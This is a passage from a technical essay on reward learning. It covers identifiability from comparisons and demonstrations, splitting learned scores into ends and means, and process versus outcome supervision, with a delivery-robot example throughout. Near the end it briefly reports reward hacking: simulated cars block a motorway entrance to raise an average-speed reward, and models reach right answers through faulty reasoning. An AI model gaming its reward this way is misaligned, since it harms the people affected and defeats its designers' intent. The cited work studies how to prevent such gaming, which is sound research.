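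The third row applies to any kind of data. If a locked gate kept every plan out of a park, the learner cannot work out from comparisons of those plans what driving through the park is worth. A neural network will still give the park a score, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Watching someone who makes no errors also doesn't show how they rank the open roads they never use. If a courier always takes the main road, we know that the tunnel and the ferry are no better, but not how much worse they are. If the main road then closes, the learner can't tell which of the two the courier would prefer. The learner would already know if the courier had compared a tunnel route with a ferry route beforehand.

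### When only the odds change

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result, their Theorem 4.2, about actions with uncertain results. Suppose a barrier opens and closes at random, so that the left lane leads to the bridge half the time and to the zone otherwise. Reaching the bridge is worth x points and reaching the zone y points. Someone deciding whether to take the lane considers the average, so their behaviour may show that

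0.5x + 0.5y = 2

but nothing about x and y separately. Now the city adjusts the barrier, and the lane leads to the bridge 75% of the time. What is taking it worth? For any number L, the values x = 2L − 2 and y = 6 − 2L fit the old behaviour and make the lane worth L in the new environment. With x = 4 and y = 0 it is worth 3 points, and with x = 1,000 and y = −996 it is worth 501.

The theorem shows that this can happen simultaneously for every action in every state where the probabilities have changed. The proof needs only two equations like those above for each action, and these always have a solution because two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other.

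The theorem covers any data that someone could compute from the average values of actions. This includes demonstrations, since people choose the lane before they know where the barrier will send them. It doesn't include noisy choices between complete plans, because a user can compare a plan in which the robot reached the bridge with one in which it reached the zone. Unlimited choices of this kind leave only two things open: where in a plan the value is placed, and a constant. If the new environment changes only how likely the old possibilities are, and the discount factor and starting place stay the same, the best plans under the learned reward are still right.

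Like demonstrations, comparisons are unreliable when an action leads somewhere it could never lead before, because no plan included that move. Even error-free comparisons are unreliable when the odds change, because they may not show how bad a rare injury is. If injuries in the pedestrian zone become ten times as likely, the learner may not know whether the robot should switch to the detour.

The theorem does not apply if the learner assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, because x and y must then be equal. But such a learner cannot represent someone who is pleased when the lane happens to lead to the bridge, unless it moves the points for that outcome to a later step.

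### Routes that drivers really take

Transport researchers have been inferring preferences from observed routes for decades. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review this work up to August 2026. In a common model, a driver chooses one road at a time until the trip ends. If every turn has a certain result and the driver doesn't discount, the model gives

P(route B) / P(route A) = e^(G(B) − G(A))

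for any two routes with the same start and destination, where G is the return and the noise has the same scale as before. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to every route on the map. If the model is right, watching which routes drivers take reveals as much about those routes as asking drivers to compare them.

The model assumes that every route on the map was open to the driver, but analysts rarely know which routes a driver could use or had thought of. Tran and colleagues consider someone who avoids a toll road. The driver may dislike paying, have to drop a child at school, lack access to a vehicle, not know about the road or want to avoid traffic. Or the driver may have used the road during a gap in the GPS record. A flexible enough reward function can fit all six cases by making the toll road unattractive. If the city abolishes the toll, the driver who disliked paying will probably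 start using the road, but the one with a child to drop off has no new reason to.

Tran and colleagues therefore recommend keeping what people can do separate from what they want. For example, a learner should represent a one-way street as part of the environment, not as something drivers strongly dislike.

The evidence is best for prediction. Tran and colleagues cite one system that plans on road networks with hundreds of millions of states and another that predicted routes to destinations missing from its training data. But new destinations on a familiar map are a mild change, much like the varied trips in the factory study by Wilde and colleagues. Tran and colleagues find much less evidence about responses to real tolls and closures, or about whether rewards learned on one road network carry over to another.

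Real tolls and closures could also supply the second environment that the identifiability theorems require. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose surroundings change over time, as long as the person adapts and keeps the same goals. But other drivers adapt too, so when a bridge closes, traffic builds up on other roads. An analyst who still uses the old travel times may then conclude that a driver dislikes one of those roads when the driver is avoiding the new traffic on it.

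## Can a learned score be split into a part for the end and a part for the means?

A closed bridge changes how a robot can travel, but not necessarily where people want their parcels. If a learned score came in two parts, one for the end and one for the means, a designer could revise one and keep the other. For a complete plan h with result r(h), such a split has the form

V(h) = E(r(h)) + M(h),

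where V is the total score, E the end score and M the means score. The trouble is that a complete plan determines its result, so M can depend on anything that E depends on. Take any function g of the result, add it to E and subtract it from M:

V(h) = [E(r(h)) + g(r(h))] + [M(h) − g(r(h))]

Every plan keeps its total, so no comparison changes. Suppose the robot can deliver to the front door or to a locker, and can reach each by a quiet road or through the pedestrian zone. Here are three ways to split the same totals, with the end score first:

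| Plan | Total | First split | Second split | Third split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, quiet road | 10 | 10 + 0 | 0 + 10 | 7 + 3 |
| Door, zone | 6 | 10 − 4 | 0 + 6 | 7 − 1 |
| Locker, quiet road | 7 | 7 + 0 | 0 + 7 | 10 − 3 |
| Locker, zone | 3 | 7 − 4 | 0 + 3 | 10 − 7 |

All three splits predict the same choices. In the first, the user prefers the door and dislikes the zone. In the second, the destination has no value of its own. In the third, the locker is the better destination, but the user dislikes every way of getting there.

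They also score the quiet road 4 points above the zone whenever the destination is the same, and the fixed-result test measures this difference. Only functions of the result can move between the parts, because if two splits give the same totals, the change in E offsets the change in M, and the change in E depends only on the result. We can therefore always move all the value into the means score, as in the second split. We can't move it all into the end score if the user cares which road the robot takes, unless we redescribe the result to include the road.

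### Two assumptions that fix the split

One option is to assume that the two attributes don't interact, so that a road has the same means score wherever it leads. This rules out the second split and also the third, where the quiet road scores 3 on the way to the door and −3 on the way to the locker. Only a constant is then left undetermined, as with the separate scales for time and crossings.

Under this assumption, three of the four plans are enough to find the split. With totals of 10, 6 and 7, the zone lowers the score by 4 points and the locker lowers it by 3, so the fourth plan should score 3. If the user's choices instead give it a score of 5, the zone lowers the score by 4 points on the way to the door but only 2 on the way to the locker, and the score can't be split without an interaction between the two parts. Conjoint measurement tests for this kind of failure.

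We can also require the means score to average zero over the routes to each result, which works even when the attributes interact. With the fourth plan at 5, the door gets an end score of 8 and the locker 6, a difference of 2. But the door plan scores 3 more than the locker plan on the quiet roads, and 1 more through the zone.

The average also depends on which routes exist. If the city opens a third route to the door, past a school, and the user gives it a total of 2, the door's end score falls from 8 to 6. That is no higher than the locker's score, although the user's opinion of the original four plans hasn't changed.

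Of the two assumptions, only "no interaction" is a claim about the user, and the user's choices can refute it. The zero average is a convention that fits any user, so it gives no information about what the user wants.

### What fixes the parts in existing methods

The same freedom affects reward decomposition in general, where one reward function is written as a sum of parts with separate meanings. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give two useless decompositions that are valid for any reward function. One divides the reward equally among the parts, and the other puts all of it in the first part. A method needs a further condition to choose a better decomposition.

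Grimm and Singh want a robot to be able to collect each part without collecting the others. For each part, they train a behaviour that pursues only that part. They then adjust the parts to maximise the amount the behaviours collect from their own parts minus the amount they collect from the others' parts. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, their method, when set to produce four parts, put each corner's reward in a separate part.

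This condition tends to separate ends from each other rather than from means. Suppose one road leads to the door and another to the locker, and the robot makes one trip. It earns 10 points for reaching the door or 7 for reaching the locker, plus 2 for taking either road, because both are quiet. If each destination is grouped with its road, the two behaviours collect 12 and 9 points from their own parts and none from the other's, for a score of 21. If the destinations form one part and the roads the other, the score is at most 10, because the robot can't reach a destination without taking a road.

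Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with pairs of language model answers, one preferred and one rejected. A model turns each answer into a list of a few thousand numbers, and they subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward.

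Principal components are at right angles to each other, but they don't reliably match individual attributes when those attributes vary together. Suppose the content and length of answers vary equally, with a correlation of 0.6. The first component is then content plus length, which accounts for 80% of the variation, and the second is content minus length, so neither component separates content from length.

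The choices also have little influence on the directions. The derivation by Luo and colleagues uses each difference only as a product with itself, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers would give the same directions. The directions describe how the answers in a pair differ, including in ways that nobody cares about. The method uses people's preferences later, when it gives each direction a weight.

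A third method, from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), treats each user's weights as the sum of a part shared by the population and a personal part. Here too, we can add any amount to the shared part and subtract it from everyone's personal part without changing anyone's total weights. A penalty on the squared size of both parts selects one split. Suppose one user values an attribute at 3 and another values it at 1. Eldagla and colleagues penalise personal parts a thousand times as heavily as the shared part, which puts the shared value at almost exactly 2, whereas equal penalties would put it at 1.

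Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning treats the reward as a list of objectives, such as speed and safety, with a weight for each. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) proves that noisy comparisons reveal the weights if the compared plans differ in every direction that the objectives allow. But the calculation requires every plan's score on each objective, so somebody has to define the objectives first.

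Comparisons of complete plans can't show whether a designer defined the objectives well. Suppose a user's total score for a plan is 2a + 3m, where a is punctuality and m is quietness. This equals 2(a + m) + 1m. A designer who defined the first objective as a + m instead of a would find a weight of 1 on quietness instead of 3. Both versions give every plan the same total, so they fit the user's choices equally well.

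### Do the parts mean what their labels say?

| Work | Are the parts discovered or imposed? | What tests their meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Singh | Discovered, from a reward function known in advance | Maps of where each part pays out |
| Luo and colleagues | Discovered, from differences between answers | Accuracy on questions with labelled attributes |
| Eldagla and colleagues | The directions are discovered, the division into shared and personal is imposed | Planted preferences and predictions of new choices |
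| Cherukuri and Lala | Imposed by the designer | Nothing in the theorem, which takes the objectives as given |

The parts that Grimm and Singh found have no labels. On three Atari games, the parts mostly gave reward in separate areas of the screen, and almost every reward went almost entirely to one part. The division is tidy, but a person still has to look at the maps and decide what each part is about. The division also varies from run to run. On the grid, one run put all four corners into the same part, and Grimm and Singh kept the best of four runs for their experiments.

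Luo and colleagues tested their 100 leading directions on questions with labels such as "humour". With the smaller of their two reward models, one direction was the most accurate for humour (96.4%) and tied for the most accurate for user-friendliness (79.8%). Another was the most accurate for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luck can't explain such scores, since the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64% on a test of 80 questions. But a direction that is the most accurate for two labels has no obvious label of its own, and Luo and colleagues did not examine the directions individually.

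The method also adapts to a new preference by using five labelled comparisons to weight the directions. This raised accuracy on the same set of attributes to 90.0%, from 71.4% for an ordinary reward model. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so much of the gain came from having many directions to choose from, regardless of what they represented.

Planting a known preference is a stricter test. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with different tastes, and each user's own learned direction predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's did. On two data sets from real people, a person's own direction did no better than someone else's. To check that the method could have detected personal preferences, they planted one among the real answers, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real data may therefore contain little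 personal preference, or those preferences may be weaker than the planted one or take a form the method can't represent.

The method could predict well without finding the right parts. Even in the artificial population, it matched about half of the users to someone else's tastes.

The labels can be unreliable. To find a direction for a concept such as "repetition", Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write answers with more and less of it and took the average difference. They then repeated this with a second language model, using identical instructions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite, the two models' examples gave directions that scored 0.67 on average across six concepts. Repetition scored −0.25, although both sets of examples looked correct. Directions from two halves of the same model's examples scored about 0.95, so the disagreement was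 not just noise. A part that a designer labels "considerate manner" could likewise depend on who wrote the examples of considerate behaviour.

A split into an end score and a means score can be given a simple check without such examples. Two plans with the same result must get the same end score, and the means score must predict which of them the user picks. All three splits in the first table pass this check, including the one that makes the locker the better destination. The check can therefore rule out some wrong labels, but passing it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

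### Task rewards and style rewards

Robot designers often build the two parts separately instead of splitting a finished score. Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet. They describe the task reward as what to do, such as moving at a given speed, and the style reward as how to do it. The style reward comes from a neural network that learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive states in recorded motion from pairs in the robot's own movement. This reward is higher when the robot's movement looks like the recording.

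The robot could stand on its hind legs but had trouble sitting down again. When trained with task rewards alone, it fell forward onto outstretched front legs and overloaded the knees of the real machine. The researchers then recorded the robot standing up and used the reversed recording as a style for sitting down. With this style, the robot squatted before it tipped forward, which softened the landing. Both ways of sitting down end with the robot on four legs, so the comparison nearly holds the result fixed, though damaged knees would count as part of the result.

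The two parts are separate in the program, but each mixes ends and means. The task reward includes small penalties for joint torque, speed and acceleration, which concern how the robot moves. The recording for another skill, ducking under a table, shows both the low posture the robot should reach and how to get there. The robot maximises the sum of the two rewards, and Vollenweider and colleagues warn that, for complex movements, it is hard to write task rewards that don't conflict with the style.

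Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, learn the manner from preferences instead. Their method, SARA, takes sets of preferred and non-preferred plans, which don't have to come in pairs. A neural network learns a summary of each set that distinguishes it from the other. At every step, the reward is the similarity between the plan so far and the summary of the preferred set.

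In one experiment, the researchers added this learned reward to a known task reward for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. An imaginary labeller wanted the arm to move counterclockwise. The preferred set contained only counterclockwise movements to a large, easy target. The other set came from an arm trained on the task reward alone, which moved in whichever direction was shorter, so the two sets overlapped. The researchers then gave the arm a small target that was quicker to reach clockwise. The arm went clockwise with the task reward alone but counterclockwise with both rewards, even though this earned less task reward.

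So a learned preference about manner can carry over to a harder target, but the experiment doesn't show that the learned part was only about manner. The location of the hard target appeared only in the non-preferred set, so the learned reward could have penalised that location as well as the direction of movement. The arm might still have reached the target because the task reward favoured it. Rajaram and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and no real person chose the plans.

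Adding a learned score to a known one can also count the end twice. In the first table, the user prefers the locker by the quiet road (7) to the door through the zone (6). Suppose an engineer writes a task reward of 10 for the door and 7 for the locker, and a learner recovers the user's totals from comparisons of all four plans. The locker plan then scores 14 and the door plan 16, so the robot drives through the zone.

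A safer way is to include the task reward in the preference model from the start and fit only the remainder. Here the remainder is 0 for the quiet road and −4 for the zone. If the engineer had doubled the task reward, the totals would still be correct, but the remainders would be −10 and −14 for the routes to the door, and −7 and −11 for the routes to the locker. The part labelled "manner" would then include a 3-point penalty for going to the door instead of the locker.

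### When the manner belongs to the whole plan

The formula V = E + M doesn't require the means score, M, to be a sum over steps. Most learners model it as one, so they can't represent some ordinary preferences about how things are done.

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day and crosses a river by the left or the right bridge each time. The user wants variety, so that the people living near one bridge don't get all the traffic. Write l₁ and r₁ for the rewards of using the left and right bridge on the first delivery, and l₂ and r₂ for the second. Then

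G(left, right) + G(right, left) = l₁ + r₂ + r₁ + l₂ = G(left, left) + G(right, right).

The two varied plans have the same combined return as the two repetitive ones, so the varied plans can't both have higher returns than the repetitive ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because the equation already allows different rewards for the first and second delivery. The same problem arises for a user who wants the same bridge both times, since the repetitive plans can't both have higher returns than the varied ones either.

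If the training data includes all the pairs equally often, the learned score will be the same whichever bridges the robot takes, as if this user didn't care. If the data includes only comparisons between left-left and left-right, the score will favor the right bridge. The robot will then use the right bridge for both deliveries, which the user wanted to avoid.

Adding up rewards can also hide the order of events. Suppose the robot visits a pharmacy and a bakery, returning to the same square after each. Both orders involve the same steps, so without discounting they have the same return. Discounting can make the returns differ, but only by making one errand more urgent than the other.

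Adding memory to the state solves these problems. If the state records which bridge the robot used last, the reward function can give a point for using the other one. *Learning Temporal Plan Preferences from Examples* (Seimetz, Eifler and Hoffmann) uses the same idea in automated planning. It expresses preferences as formulas such as "a before b" or "a at most once", and turns each formula into an extra fact that is true or false at the end of the plan.

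Seimetz and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn such a formula from examples. A simulated user labelled up to 50 plans as good or bad according to a hidden formula, and the program searched for the shortest formulas that fitted all the labels. They found that it could often learn formulas of reasonable size. Every plan already achieved the required goals, so many of the labels were about how the plan achieved them. However, the simulated user judged one property at a time and never made a mistake, so its labels were much more informative than overall choices between two plans.

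Some of the learned formulas differed from the hidden one but matched it on every possible plan in that environment. For example, if the only way to the pharmacy is over the bridge, "cross the bridge before visiting the bakery" may fit as well as "visit the pharmacy before the bakery". If the city builds a second route to the pharmacy, a plan can satisfy the pharmacy formula without satisfying the bridge formula.

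Each yes-or-no fact remembered in the state can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024. If the state includes the entire history, a reward function can express any ranking of complete plans but need not predict anything about new ones. The redescription objection also applies again, so the designer has to leave the history out of the description of the result.

SARA's reward at each step depends on the whole plan so far, so it can in principle take order into account. But in the setting Rajaram and colleagues describe, the robot chooses its action from the current state alone, so the state must also record the first crossing. Otherwise, the robot has no basis for choosing the bridge that would add variety.

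### Do people add up steps?

There is little evidence that people judge plans by adding up steps, according to Bewley and Lecue (2022) in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. A person would have to assess each step independently and then add up all the assessments accurately, with equal weight. Bewley and Lecue defend the assumption that people do this as simple and mathematically convenient.

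People may not judge a plan by adding up its moments. According to the peak-end rule, they remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. Suppose a user watches two trips. The first has three minutes that are each unpleasant to degree 5, and the second adds a fourth minute of degree 1. The total unpleasantness is 15 for the first trip and 16 for the second, so the first should be better. But if the user averages the peak and the end, the scores are 5 and 3, and the user prefers the second. A learner that assumes a sum would infer that the user likes the mildly unpleasant last minute.

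Bewley and Lecue also suspect that people may judge a clip by what nearly happened or, as in the delivery-van study by Knox and colleagues, by what they expect to happen next. They did not measure either effect, but they tried to reduce the first by showing clips side by side in an endless loop, with no time limit, so that people could review every part.

Their own learning method first uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each complete plan. It then divides that score equally among the plan's steps, because there is no way to know beforehand which steps earned it. The reward for a kind of situation is the average share among steps spent in that situation. Suppose one ten-minute plan scores 30 and consists of five minutes waiting at the kerb and five on a quiet road, while another scores 10 and spends all ten minutes in the zone. The zone gets 1 point per minute, and the quiet road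 and the kerb each get 3, even if the user doesn't care about the kerb.

Only the second stage requires the score to be a sum over steps. We can find out whether a user cares about the manner by comparing the first-stage scores of two plans with the same result, even if the user judges plans by their peaks and endings. The sum matters when the robot has to score a plan that nobody has compared with any other.

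## Does feedback on single steps separate them better?

Bewley and Lecue's equal shares are a crude solution to the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how much each step contributed to a verdict on the whole plan. If a user rejects a 26-minute delivery because of one bad minute, the learner can't tell which minute was at fault, and it needs verdicts on other plans to narrow down the possibilities.

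One alternative is to ask about individual steps. Researchers call this process supervision, and they call feedback on the whole plan outcome supervision. In theoretical work, the outcome label is usually the plan's total return, which includes any points for how the plan is carried out. In work on language models, it is usually a check of the final answer, which ignores how the answer was reached. A delivery robot trained on total returns can learn to keep out of the pedestrian zone, but training only on whether the parcel arrived doesn't discourage crossing the zone unless crossing makes deliveries fail more often.

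### What a learner loses by seeing only totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the loss is smaller than most people expected. In their setting, the learner is given n recorded plans of H steps each, with each plan's total reward scaled to between 0 and 1. It also has a list of N candidate reward functions, including the true one, and picks the candidate whose totals best fit the recorded totals by least squares. It then uses that function to predict the average total of a new way of behaving.

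The main assumption is coverage. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new behaviour takes an action in a state and how often the recorded behaviour did. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted average is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n).

Four times as many plans halve this bound, and plans that are twice as long require eight times as many for the same accuracy.

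The result is surprising because C depends on single steps. Suppose a route has ten forks, both lanes at each fork lead to the next one, and the recorded robot picked lanes by tossing a coin. A new robot that always turns left uses each left lane twice as often as the recorded robot did, so C is 2. But it follows its one route 1,024 times as often, and that number doubles with every extra fork. Many earlier bounds for learning from comparisons depended on the ratio for whole routes, which made whole-plan feedback look hopeless for long plans.

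The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A good fit means that the errors in the learned step rewards add up to about zero along the recorded plans, but single errors can still be large. A new behaviour might then combine steps whose errors don't cancel. To see why this is unlikely, suppose there are two ways to reach a bridge, with total errors a and b, and two ways to continue from it, with total errors c and d. What the robot does after the bridge doesn't depend on how it got there, so the recorded plans include all four combinations, and

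a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d are all close to 0.

So a and b must be nearly equal, and c and d must both be close to −a. Every approach to the bridge has about the same error, and every way onwards has about the opposite error. Jia and colleagues show that this can fail only at places the recorded robot seldom visited, and the new robot visits those places at most C times as often as the recorded robot did. On the new robot's plans that avoid those places, the total error so far stays close to a fixed amount for each place and returns to about zero at the end.

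That fixed amount is a potential, so the theorem is a good reason to choose among plans using whole-plan feedback, but it is no reason to trust the learned reward of a particular step.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons. For these comparisons, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. One of its factors is about 400 if returns span 3 points and about 163,000 if they span 6.

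Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many plans each kind of feedback needs. They let each of a plan's H steps be worth up to 1 point. With good coverage, a learner given only the totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² plans to get within ε of the best behaviour, and one given every step's reward needs at least on the order of H³/ε². For a delivery of 26 one-minute steps, whole-plan feedback could therefore need about 26 times as many plans. But step feedback needs 26 labels per plan, so the number of labels is no smaller. By this count, step labels save people effort only if judging a step is quicker than judging a plan.

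### When one wrong step spoils the plan

These results assume that a plan's total is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step is right. Suppose a route has 20 forks, and one wrong lane means the parcel never arrives. A robot that tosses a coin at each fork will deliver about one parcel in a million, and its failures give almost no information about which lanes were wrong. With step labels, one trip would be enough to learn the right lane at every fork. Ren and Xie prove that a learner told only whether each plan succeeded may need twice as many plans for each added step, even when C is no more than 2.

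Step rewards can make learning much faster even when plans are short. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that choose which plans to try. Their algorithm learns efficiently from totals or from comparisons in many environments. But they also construct a two-step problem whose reward has d parameters, where learning from totals takes a number of attempts exponential in d, while learning from step rewards takes roughly d²/ε² attempts.

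Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is even more pessimistic about long plans, and covers factories as well as AI systems. Here the only label is success or failure at the end. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so that at most a fraction η of it survives, with η below 1. If the difference right after the step is Δ², measured by a standard statistical distance, then telling good from bad k steps before the end takes at least

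n = (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

success reports, where ε is the allowed chance of error. Turning this around gives a critical horizon of about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps, beyond which n reports are too few. With a million reports and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7.

Suppose the delivery robot is either on schedule or behind, and has a 5% chance of switching at each junction. Emadi's formula for two conditions gives η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. The number of reports needed therefore grows about eightfold for every ten junctions further back.

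Emadi says this doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length in the cases the bound is about. The example with 20 forks fits that explanation. Success there becomes a sum if the state records whether every lane so far was right and the trip earns a point at the end if they all were. But then only one recorded trip in a million ends in the right state, so C is also about a million.

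It doesn't fit the robot that runs late, since both conditions are common at every junction and coverage is fine. With 40 junctions still to go, being behind lowers the chance of a punctual arrival by only 1.5 percentage points. An effect this small is hard to detect, but a learner that misjudges the step also loses very little punctuality. The two results are compatible here because Jia and colleagues put a limit on that loss, while Emadi asks whether the learner can identify the bad step. Emadi's bound also counts only the success reports, but his definition of outcome supervision allows the learner to see the journey, and such a learner could check whether the robot was behind after the junction.

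All this changes if the user cares about what the robot did at the junction, not just when it arrived. The user dislikes that step just as much 40 junctions later, but reports that the robot arrived on time don't show it.

Emadi proposes checking the work along the way, so that each step only has to be traceable as far as the next check. If every stage blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best. In one example, a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and η = 0.85 has a critical horizon of about 47 stages, so it needs at least one check before the end.

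### Right answers from wrong steps

The best-known experiments use mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer but people usually have to check the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having the models imitate solutions people had written. They also had people look for mistakes in the models' solutions that reached the right answer.

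| Training | How the model picked among its attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar results but different reasoning, as one would expect if checking the outcome has little effect on how it is reached. The last column is very noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree there was a mistake, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

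Unexpectedly, the predictions of reward models trained on final answers matched people's step labels more closely than the final-answer labels. Training a language model against such a reward model, with no human solutions except a few examples in the prompt, reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%. So a model can sometimes learn which steps are sound from outcomes alone, perhaps because sound steps are the simplest explanation of right answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their data.

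In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more step labels, about 800,000. They trained reward models to pick the best of many attempted solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. This comparison is a little unfair because the two models learned from different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment where both models learned from the same solutions and a large model supplied the labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment, meaning that step labels make it easier to learn which steps were wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so learning only that one of them failed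 gives little information.

Later work extended this to systems that use tools such as search engines and calculators. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolComp* that reward models trained on step labels chose a correct attempt more often than those trained on outcomes, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for attempts from a fine-tuned one. A language model wrote the training labels.

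In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled each step that tool-using systems took and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Three reference language models matched the final human labels only 67% to 72% of the time, so good step labels for agents are still expensive. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this expense by having a model label each step and then predict the outcome. They reward the model only for predicting the outcome correctly, on the theory that checking the steps properly helps it do so. Their small model performed strongly on a test of step labelling after training on just 3,200 solutions.

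Comparisons of complete plans can be hard to learn from even when the learner starts with a roughly correct reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with an engineer's reward in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and use comparisons to learn a correction for each step. In one of their simulations, a reward for average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that traffic already on the motorway can go faster. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in all four environments, but the results were noisy, and they suspect that credit assignment was the cause. In the longest task, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin, the learner has to work out which steps mattered from a single answer about two plans of 5,760 steps each.

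Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this suspicion. They kept complete plans because they simulated the preferences from total rewards, which is a poor model of how people judge short segments. When the engineer's reward ranks a pair wrongly, the learner could either raise the score of the better plan or lower the score of the worse one. They steer it towards lowering the worse plan's score, on the assumption that engineers' mistakes usually make bad behaviour look too good. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from the researchers and not from the user's answer.

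### A correct step and a liked step

Almost all of these step labels ask whether the step serves the end:

| Work | What makes a step good |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | It is accurate, and nobody would have to undo it to reach the correct solution |
| Lightman and colleagues | It is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moves towards the solution |
| Nath and colleagues | It is a reasonable action towards the final answer |

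*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) similarly has a language model mark the steps at which a program operating a computer makes "meaningful, verifiable progress".

These rules do cover some aspects of manner. A rater who follows them will reject a right answer reached by bad logic, and Lightman and colleagues also cared about whether the reasoning was easy to follow. But the instructions set the standard, and raters are supposed to apply it even if they disagree with it. Two raters may disagree about whether an algebraic solution is elegant, but both should mark its steps as correct.

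Labels that a program computes from outcomes capture even less of how a person wants the task done. A common method runs many continuations from each step and counts how many succeed. Suppose the robot delivers 95% of parcels from a certain fork, 98% after entering the pedestrian zone and 90% after taking the detour. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the robot's usual choice at that point, so entering the zone has an advantage of +0.03 and the detour has one of −0.05. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best behaviour as the original reward. If the original reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, the zone will get the higher label even when the user hates crossings.

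Many designers want step rewards to preserve the behaviour that is best for the final outcome. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the condition for this, which is that every action that is best by total step reward is also best by outcome. For someone who would rather risk a failed delivery than send a robot through a crowd, good step rewards ought to break that condition.

Designers can also reward steps and outcomes together, but then they have to choose how much each counts. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) scores a solution to a mathematics problem by its share of correct steps and by its final answer, and tries three ways of weighting them. Compare a solution that has nine of its ten steps right but a wrong answer with one that has half its steps right and a correct answer:

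| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Good steps, wrong answer | Poor steps, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The weight sets how much to give up for good steps, much like the number of minutes a user would give up to avoid a crossing, but it was chosen without asking any users.

To reveal a preference about means, users would have to answer a different question. Suppose that from a fork the robot can reach the same square either through the zone, in 3 minutes with one crossing, or by a detour, in 8 minutes with none. With the usual penalties of 1 point per minute and 4 per crossing, the total penalty is 7 points for the zone and 8 for the detour. A user with these preferences should call the zone the right choice, although they dislike the crossing. If the robot instead waits at the fork for five minutes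 before entering the zone, both routes take 8 minutes, but the zone's penalty rises to 12 points, so the user's choice of the detour would reveal the dislike.

The user may still only be worried about the parcel. Here is how three users might answer different questions about the fork, if the robot waits so that both lanes take 8 minutes:

| Question | Objects to robots among pedestrians | Fears for the parcel in a crowd | Minds neither |
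|---|---|---|---|
| Does the zone lane lead towards the door? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which lane should the robot take? | Detour | Detour | Either |
| Which lane would you prefer if the parcel were certain to arrive undamaged either way? | Detour | Either | Either |

Only the last question separates the first user from the second. It applies the fixed-result test to a single decision and has the same limits. One advantage of asking about a single fork instead of whole routes is that fewer other attributes differ between the options.

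Questions about single steps can't capture a user's wish for two deliveries to use different bridges. A user who saw only the second crossing couldn't judge it without knowing which bridge the robot had taken in the morning.

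## Which questions separate ends from means better?

Comparing whole plans can reveal what the user minds about them if the tester chooses plans that differ in only one respect.

### Four plans and six pairs

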